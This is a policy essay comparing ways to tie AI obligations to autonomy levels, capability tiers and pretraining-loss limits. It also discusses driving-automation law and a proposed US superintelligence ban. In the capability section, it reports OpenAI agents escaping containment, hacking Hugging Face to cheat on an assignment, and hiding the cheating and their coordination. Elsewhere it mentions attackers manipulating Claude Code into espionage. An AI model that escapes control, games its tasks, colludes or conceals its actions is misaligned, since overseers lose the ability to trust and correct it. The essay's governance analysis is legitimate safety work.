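Companies usually have to decide which controls an agent needs before it goes live. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) base that decision on three risk tiers in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor picks one of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data, the number of systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

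An agent is in the High tier if any score is 3 or its autonomy is Level 5. Otherwise, it is Medium if its highest score is 2 and Low if every score is 1, although Level 3 or 4 can raise a borderline case to Medium. ARC also uses the average score, with a cut point of 1.5, but the average can never change the tier. Any agent that averages at least 1.5 must have a score of 2 or 3, which already makes it Medium or High.

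Low-tier agents need documentation and audit logs. The Medium tier adds controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the High tier adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

Under these rules, an agent with less autonomy can need stricter controls. Liu and colleagues place a typical decision-support system, at Level 1 or 2, in the High tier because it may handle regulated medical or financial data, and a typical transaction agent, at Level 3, in the Medium tier. The principle is sensible, but the transaction example is doubtful. ARC's scoring guide assigns a score of 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions, yet they give the transaction agent a 1 on that dimension. A 3 would have put it in the High tier too. Liu and colleagues say that their scores are illustrative and that different assessors may reach different results.

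In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each agent a profile of separate ratings from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, rather than combining the factors into a tier. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with a moderate ability to change its environment rates 2 in a simulation, 3 if it affects the world only through people, and 4 if it acts on physical objects directly.

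| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, have the same autonomy rating, but nobody would give them the same safeguards.

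Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each dimension to a different kind of duty. Autonomy determines how closely people should supervise an agent, from periodic review to continuous monitoring with a way to override it. Efficacy determines the safety measures, and goal complexity determines how hard it is to check that the agent is pursuing the right aims. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. A profile of all four ratings describes an agent better than a single level does, but they don't set the ratings at which a duty would become compulsory. They also recommend regular reassessment, since a new tool or a different deployment can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same.

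### The argument and its premises

The argument for tying duties to autonomy has three premises. The people who deploy a system choose how much autonomy it gets. Regulators and courts can hold those people responsible. The less people oversee a system, the fewer chances they have to catch its errors. If all three are true, duties should rise with the level of autonomy.

Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy when they deploy it, as Feng and colleagues show by describing a research assistant at five levels. But users can change the level afterwards. Someone who approves every request without reading it has turned a Level 4 agent into something close to Level 5, though it would still be certified at Level 4. Liu and colleagues list "YOLO" modes, which bypass permission requests, among the risks of coding assistants. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so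 a Level 3 certificate doesn't guarantee that the agent consults a person.

A regulator could partly address this by basing duties on the highest level that a product's settings allow, but inattention is harder to regulate. Feng and colleagues warn against relying on small differences between levels. They argue that if a Level 4 agent needs only one click from a user to earn money, its risks are similar to those of a Level 5 agent that earns money alone.

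It can be hard to hold one person responsible for choosing an agent's level of autonomy, because several people often share the choice. A developer builds the agent, a business configures it and an employee decides what to approve. The employee may not understand their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

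Attackers are a worse problem, because they choose the level of autonomy and don't intend to accept responsibility. Liu and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the coding agent Claude Code into spying on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack autonomously. Duties on whoever deploys the agent do little to stop such attackers, so the developer has to build in protections against misuse before anyone picks a level.

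**Less oversight means fewer chances to catch errors.** In a simple model, an agent takes *n* consequential actions and gets a share *p* of them wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the mistakes. The expected number of uncaught mistakes is *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*). With 200 actions and a 1% error rate, that is 0.4 if the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes and 2 if there is no reviewer.

The premise therefore holds when the reviewer is effective. A bored reviewer who catches 10% of errors leaves 1.8 uncaught, which is hardly better than no review, but the agent's official level doesn't depend on how well the reviewer performs. The formula also leaves out how bad each mistake is. The calculator agent and an agent controlling a hospital's drug pumps could both be at Level 5. ARC would put both in the High tier, because Level 5 alone is enough, and so would recommend third-party validation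 even for the calculator agent, which may be a trivial script.

The three premises support a narrower conclusion than the usual one: when the possible consequences are similar, an agent that works with less supervision needs stronger measures to prevent and catch its mistakes. They don't imply that a low autonomy level makes the other safeguards unnecessary.

### Larch at two levels

Larch is a hypothetical model that can help a novice fix failing laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Suppose one customer uses it as a Level 1 adviser and another as an unattended Level 5 agent with a purchasing account.

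| Duty | Larch as an adviser (Level 1) | Larch as an unattended agent (Level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit its actions | Little to limit, since a person acts on its advice | Spending caps and a list of permitted tools |
| Monitor its work | Periodic review of its answers | Continuous monitoring and a tested off-switch |
| Name someone responsible for its operation | The person who acts on the advice | A named manager at the company running it |
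| Test for hazardous skills | Required | Required, with the tools connected |
| Block dangerous help with viruses | Required | Required |
| Secure the model's weights | Required | Required at the same strength |

The duties in the top three rows change with the level of autonomy because they guard against Larch's own mistakes, which a person can catch at Level 1. The other duties mostly guard against misuse by people. A novice planning an attack could describe a failed experiment to Larch, read the diagnosis and try again. Level 1 gives the novice complete control over Larch, as intended, but that control wouldn't protect anyone from the attack.

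Autonomy is relevant to misuse. An unattended Larch could order materials as well as explain how to use them, so testers should repeat their tests with the tools connected. But limiting Larch to Level 1 would leave the main hazard in place. ARC would probably put a public version of Larch in the High tier at either level, because public-facing agents score 3 for the scale of potential harm. None of ARC's twelve dimensions specifically covers the model's dangerous capabilities.

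The example also shows why autonomy levels are a poor measure of progress in AI, since Larch is equally capable at both levels. Such levels are better suited to setting duties for a particular deployment.

### What the driving levels classify

Supporters of autonomy-based governance often cite the levels of driving automation. Liu and colleagues say these levels show how an autonomy scale can serve as a basis for regulation, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt them for their own autonomy ratings. However, the standard that defines the levels is narrower than its reputation suggests.

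SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), the latest revision, classifies features that do some or all of the driving for a sustained period. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must supervise continually. Levels 3 and 4 cover automated driving in defined conditions, but only Level 3 relies on a person to take over when needed. At Level 5, the feature can drive wherever people can. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only briefly.

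The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. It reflects the role designers expect each party to play, not what each party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver. SAE International states that the document is not a safety standard.

Governments have used the levels in different ways. The US Department of Transportation adopted them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. China has kept classification separate from safety requirements. Its standard for grading driving automation is only recommended, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). The safety requirements are in a mandatory standard, which China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026)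 reported in August.

### Why Britain wrote its own test

In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They explained the SAE levels at length but chose not to tie their recommendations to any of them.

One reason was that the Commissions wanted a regulator to verify that a car could drive itself safely. The 2021 edition of the SAE standard said that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, which expresses what the feature's designers intend. The Commissions also found that people understood the levels differently, even people who worked in the field. A common mistake was to think that only Level 5 cars could complete a trip without human help. A Level 4 car can also do so if the whole trip stays within its defined conditions.

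The Commissions also considered who is to blame when something goes wrong. Driving technology improves gradually, but they reasoned that people either pay attention or they don't. Research shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it, so once someone is allowed to look away from the road, it is unfair to blame them for missing a hazard. The Commissions therefore wanted one clear legal line between cars that a human drives and cars that drive themselves. While a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving but must still be fit to drive, insure the car and report accidents. As with Larch, only some duties move when autonomy rises.

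Parliament implemented the recommendations in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A car satisfies the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The test therefore combines a fact about autonomy with a judgement about safety, and the same car could pass in one place and fail in another.

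Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary decides whether a car qualifies for authorisation. The secretary must first publish safety principles, approved by Parliament, that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a feature may drive and whether it needs a user-in-charge. A designated company, which must be of good repute and financially sound, has general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. The secretary can suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspected breach. None of these provisions was in force when the Act became law.

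Like autonomy certificates, the British scheme depends on an outside body, covers a particular system in a particular setting and requires evidence beyond the developer's word. The Act handles responsibility better, since one company, named in a public register, has to answer for each authorised car. It also supports the idea that duties can depend on whether a person is supervising. But Britain chose its own threshold and evidence standard, so SAE International can revise its levels without changing anyone's legal duties.

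Cars are also an easier case than general-purpose AI. Most of the danger from a self-driving car comes from its driving, so testing how it drives unsupervised covers most of what can go wrong. A model like Larch can be dangerous in ways unrelated to the job its owner gave it.

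## Attaching obligations to levels of general capability

Larch's skill with viruses is as dangerous when it only gives advice as when it acts unattended, so some protections have to depend on what a system can do. One approach is to rank systems by general capability and set duties for each rank. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has designed a scheme roughly like this. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would go further and ban systems above a certain level.

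### The case for one ladder

The argument for attaching obligations to general capability is that useful and harmful tasks draw on the same skills. An AI that can read scientific papers, write working code and plan a long project can help a poisoner as well as a chemist. If so, many hazards should increase together as general capability grows, and a single capability level could replace many separate hazard tests.

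Narrow systems are the clearest counterexamples to tying obligations to general capability. A program that designs toxic molecules may do nothing else, so it would rank near the bottom of any general scale. A supporter can reply that the general level only sets a minimum. Every Level 4 model would get strong protections, and separate rules would cover specialised tools, much as separate laws now cover explosives and pathogens. This is a reasonable way to regulate, but a supporter who proposes it accepts that one scale isn't enough.

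A better argument for the ladder is that nobody can list every danger in advance. Developers test for help with biological weapons because someone thought of that risk, but a danger nobody has thought of has no test or threshold. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide both the cheating and their coordination. A test of one agent's hacking skill might not have predicted that so many agents would work together. A duty that begins at a level of general capability applies whether or not anyone predicted the particular failure.

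Such a duty can't be very specific, because a developer can't train a model to refuse help with a weapon that nobody has imagined. But several safeguards work against unknown dangers as well as known ones. A developer can secure the model's weights, release the model to a few users first, keep logs and make sure it can withdraw the model quickly. General levels are much better suited to triggering these broad protections than to triggering filters for particular kinds of misuse.

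Supporters can also argue that a single scale is easier to legislate and negotiate. A parliament could write a level into law and leave a technical body to update the tests. Two governments that fear different harms could agree on a level without agreeing on a list of harms or showing each other how they test whether AI can help with weapons. But they might mean different things by the same level. A published scale with fixed tests would reduce that risk, though the Levels of AGI still have no benchmark.

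Finally, a ladder lets companies prepare early. A company with a Level 3 model can see what Level 4 will require and start work on it, which matters because strong security for weights takes time to build. However, companies may not have long to prepare. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A duty that began at 25% would have looked remote in March and applied by August. Lawmakers could partly solve this by requiring companies to prepare for the next level before they reach it.

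### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to defining AGI as "human-level AI". The phrase leaves open which humans and which abilities count, and AI already does some things better than anyone. Aguirre instead defines AGI as the overlap of three properties whose initials spell the term:

- Autonomy is independence of action.
- Generality is broad scope and the ability to adapt.
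- Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks.

Full AGI has competence, generality and autonomy at or above the level of the most capable people. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is very competent but narrow. A self-driving car acts independently but only drives. A chatbot that waits for a person at every step can be general and competent but has little autonomy.

Aguirre argues that people are effective because they combine the three properties, and that a system combining them could replace people altogether. He predicts that such systems would concentrate power in a few companies, disrupt most institutions and make weapons of mass destruction easier to create. They could also provoke wars between states that fear a rival's advantage, or improve themselves until nobody could control them. Aguirre thinks many of these dangers would remain even if researchers learned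 to make AI reliably do what people want, because companies and countries would still be racing one another.

This gives a general trigger a stronger basis than the argument about shared skills does. General capability is only an indirect sign of danger from biological weapons. But if the worry is that AI could take over most of what people do, broad competence and independence are themselves the danger, so a scale that measures them measures the danger directly.

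Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which can be very powerful as long as it avoids the triple overlap and people can control it. For example, a medical system could read scans better than any doctor but have little scope to act alone. Aguirre leaves open the possibility that humanity will later choose to build more independent systems, but only once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

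### Risk tiers and computing caps

The essay's regulatory tiers are based on how many of the three properties a system has in a strong form. Each tier has requirements for both training and deploying a system.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on the risk and use, and may include a safety case |
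| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case guaranteeing that limit on risk, plus requirements for security, control, an off-switch that nobody can remove, alignment and resistance to misuse |
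| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10^27 operations for training a model, which limits how powerful it can become, and 10^20 operations per second for running one, which limits how fast it can work. A system running at that speed would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days. The Tier 4 prohibition would last until countries agreed to raise the caps.

Aguirre wants governments to begin with standards for measuring and reporting computing power, then enforce the caps through law and security features built into AI chips. Only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, so inspectors would have few places to check. The caps are easier to negotiate than the rest of the scheme, both because they are easier to inspect and because two countries can count operations even if they disagree about what intelligence is.

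Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. More limited systems could qualify for protection from that rule, which would give companies a financial reason to leave out one of the properties.

The tiers come close to using one classification for both jobs. A tier shows roughly how near a system is to AGI and determines what its developer must do. But the tier depends on how many properties are strong, which describes a system only coarsely. An office assistant that works alone on many kinds of tasks but makes many mistakes is strong in autonomy and generality. An expert hacking agent that can do nothing else is strong in autonomy and intelligence. Both belong in Tier 2, although the hacking agent is plainly more dangerous.

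The safety case can correct for this, because the hacking agent's developer would have to show that its risk of major harm was below the authorised level. Larch is general and expert at many tasks, so it also needs a safety case, even as an adviser, and a competent regulator would expect that case to cover its skill with viruses. The tier sets how much a developer must prove, while most decisions about particular hazards are made in the safety case.

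Autonomy is the least stable part of the count. Aguirre counts long-range, flexible planning as part of autonomy, which makes it partly an ability, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it purely as a design choice. A customer can connect a general, expert chatbot to software tools and leave it running, which may move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3 after the developer has finished training it. A regulator would have to consider how autonomous a model could easily become, as well as how its developer planned to use it.

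Timing is also a problem, because a Tier 3 developer must get a plan approved before training, but tests can confirm a model's properties only after training has begun. The developer would have to forecast the tier from the planned computing power and from earlier models. If Aguirre is right that superhuman AGI would be inherently uncontrollable, no such system could meet the Tier 3 requirements, so the tier would in effect ban such systems even below the computing caps.

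### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

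The bill described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying a superintelligent system. A system would count as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, which is a test of general capability, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs elsewhere.

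The bill's general test seems to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar published before the full text, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the introduced bill mention only exceeding human performance. On the Levels of AGI, that change could move the threshold from Competent to Superhuman. The summary also doesn't specify which humans it means, which is Aguirre's complaint about "human-level AI".

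The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines, according to Stan, as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's training cap and the same as the one at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

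The bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The listed traits include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
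- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

As Reason describes the prohibition, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

The bill therefore uses three measures: general performance for part of the superintelligence ban, computing power for the pause, and mostly specific abilities for the precursors. Its sponsors evidently didn't think a general level was enough. The precursors also don't give the advance notice that a ladder is supposed to provide. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. If a warning sign triggers the same ban as superintelligence, developers have no intermediate stage in which to prepare.

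### Would the ban reach today's models?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. Its main evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

The wording of the research trait mostly supports the objection. The trait covers the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, without saying "fully". GovAI reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take employees days, and a prosecutor could easily call that automation. A defender of the bill could read the phrase as automating the whole process, in which case a system doing 26% of the work wouldn't qualify.

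"Greatly accelerate" leaves more room for argument. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. If AI caused at least half of the increase, progress without it would have been at most 1.5 times the earlier rate. AI would then have raised the pace by at least a third, from 1.5 to 2. Lawyers could dispute whether a third counts as "greatly".

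Other traits look at least as broad. Roll Call describes one as the capacity to deceive humans, and a poker program that bluffs has some capacity for that. Unlike Google's threshold for weapons, the bill's weapons trait, as Roll Call summarises it, doesn't specify how significant the help must be. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the computing threshold does exempt smaller ones, but it wouldn't exempt a large model with one of the banned traits.

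The objection therefore seems right about the most capable current models, if the words Reason quotes have their ordinary meaning. That doesn't show the sponsors made a mistake, since they want to stop the most advanced work and openly described current models as dangerous. Still, a law named after superintelligence would in practice draw its line well below superintelligence. Clearer wording could narrow the gap, for example by specifying how much AI must speed up research. Congress could also require a government assessment of precursors and ban only the systems that fail it.

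Google's framework already sets separate thresholds for the two parts of the research trait, acceleration and automation. Casar may also be moving towards a narrower bill. In November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress. Reason points out that the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

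Reactions to the bill give limited support to the idea that one general category makes legislation easier. Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had told the Senate in 2023 that an AI agency was needed, opposed it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but rejected a permanent ban by one country. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach. These critics shared much of the sponsors' worry about advanced AI but didn't agree with them on the duty.

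### Is AGI too contested to act on?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should replace AGI with several specific goals. They are writing about research planning, but parts of their argument apply to law. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they share a goal. They also argue that choosing which abilities count as intelligence involves political and ethical values, even when researchers present the choice as technical.

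Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, whether it can be trained for any task, and whether it can handle data it hasn't seen before. A researcher can choose one meaning and explain the choice, but in a criminal statute the choice could decide whether a company's engineers go to prison.

But legislators regulate privacy even though people also disagree about what it means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite research that treats this disagreement as useful, because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. Privacy laws state particular duties, such as getting consent before collecting certain data. A law about AI could likewise specify tests, scores and duties without settling what AGI is.

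Two of the paper's co-authors, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, also helped write the proposal to ban fully autonomous agents. The two positions are compatible because engineers don't need a theory of intelligence to check whether an agent can write and run its own code.

Graded levels address part of the complaint. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the illusion of consensus by explicitly calling for research into the disagreements behind different accounts of AGI. With several levels, someone who thinks real AGI begins at Competent and someone who reserves the term for Superhuman can still agree that a model is Expert. They would first need to agree on the tasks and the comparison group, and those choices still involve values.

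Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. They argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, so businesses and governments couldn't work out what to do from an announcement that AGI has arrived. They contrast this with the first nuclear test, an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. AI changes the economy only as people build products and reorganise their work around them, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

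Their argument is convincing for much of the economy. A hospital, for example, doesn't change how it treats patients on the day a laboratory announces a new model. The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and a single group of attackers can misuse the copy. AI companies can also adopt their own systems quickly, as Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% shows. In these cases a threshold can matter long before most businesses have changed anything. The useful thresholds, though, are for theft, attacks and automated research rather than for AGI as such.

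Graded levels do less to answer this objection, because splitting one uninformative milestone into five could just produce five uninformative ones. A regulator who attaches a duty to Level 4 has to explain what becomes riskier at that level. For weight security, a plausible explanation is that a more capable model is more useful to a thief, so it should have stronger protection.

That explanation doesn't require a sudden change at Level 4. The risk of a crash rises with the amount of alcohol a driver has drunk, and lawmakers have to draw a line somewhere. Most American states set the legal limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although drivers don't abruptly lose control at that point. The limit is useful because the relationship between alcohol and risk is dependable across drivers. A general capability level would need a similarly dependable relationship with the harm the duties attached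 to it are meant to prevent.

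## A current test case: limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on advanced AI based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's researchers already used this measure to track progress. If developers agreed to such a limit, it would also help determine when a company has to stop. Anthropic replied within two weeks, and several researchers have compared the idea with the available data.

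### How to calculate loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The second stage is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and gets rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, which is the model at the end of pretraining.

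Testers set aside some text that the model never trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order.

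Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the four tokens in a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, the loss, is about 0.80. The perplexity is about 2.24, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. If more training raised the second probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.63 and the perplexity to 1.88.

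Because of the logarithm, one confident mistake can outweigh several good predictions. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% on nine questions and 0.1% on a tenth gets nine right, with an average loss of 0.74. A model that gives the right answer 60% on eight questions and 30% on the other two, where it prefers a wrong answer, gets only eight right but has a lower average loss of 0.65. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity doesn't always select the most accurate one. For perplexity to favour a more confident model, that model must also be more accurate by a large enough margin.

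### Why researchers forecast with loss

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because only the corrections to its guesses need to be stored. A model with a loss of 0.99 can compress text to about 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 can compress it to about 1.10. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training better compressors produces most of the intelligence in modern AI, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. For instance, to predict the next line of a program well, a model needs some internal record of what the program does.

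Loss is also convenient because it tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so they can extrapolate from small, cheap training runs to a large one. It also saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) says loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Even Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

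Researchers have had less success turning a forecast of loss into a forecast of abilities. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains one attempt, which treats loss as a measure of how long a model could pass for a human writer. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Any loss above that minimum gives a judge a little evidence on each token that the writer is a model. If the gap is 0.02, a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about 230 tokens (ln 100 divided by 0.02), and halving the gap doubles the number.

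Liu calculated on this basis that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. By 2026, OpenAI's models were producing important new mathematics for far less. The comparison isn't exact, because a useful proof doesn't have to read as if a person wrote it. But the estimate assumed that progress would come from scaling up pretraining, and much of it has come from other sources.

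### OpenAI's proposal

The essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came out on 22 November. It gave the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the perplexities below are calculated from them.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects |
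|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | The earliest model in the series |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | No particular ability listed |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities |

Each loss is an average over a whole body of code, so even small differences can matter. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token rises from 37% to 47%. At a loss of 0.69, it would be 50%.

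Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

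Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to keep building smarter AI but to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on this gap, and passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

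*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The post recommends perplexity as the shared measure and calls it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Under this design, a developer would use loss to decide when to stop and evidence about monitoring to decide when to continue. The proposal therefore uses loss both to describe progress and to trigger safeguards, but not to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. It also has no named levels like those Morris and colleagues drew up.

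A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a cap on computing power such as Aguirre's, because loss reflects improvements in training efficiency. More efficient training lets researchers build a stronger model with the same number of operations, so a computing cap doesn't capture the improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the essay, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is better than computing power alone for this reason.

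### What the proposal leaves open

OpenAI doesn't say in either post where the first limit should be. Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes concludes that the plan is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate in that the plan binds no one today, but it is a little harsh on the proposal, which OpenAI presented as a starting point and released with figures that helped its competitors. By 7 December, Pachocki was telling MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

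Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list and answer:

- Developers' figures are hard to compare, partly because each company measures loss on its own private data.
- Loss doesn't correspond to tests that tell a company what to do.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
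- Nobody knows how low it can go.

The last difficulty is that part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable. Unless researchers know how much is unpredictable, they can't tell whether a loss of 0.70 is close to the lowest that pretraining can achieve.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies. They aren't very worried about the unknown floor or the lack of matching tests, because those problems concern when to slow down, and they believe it is already time to do so. Someone who doesn't share that belief still needs a reason to set the first limit at a particular value.

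### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for sharing the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

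| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

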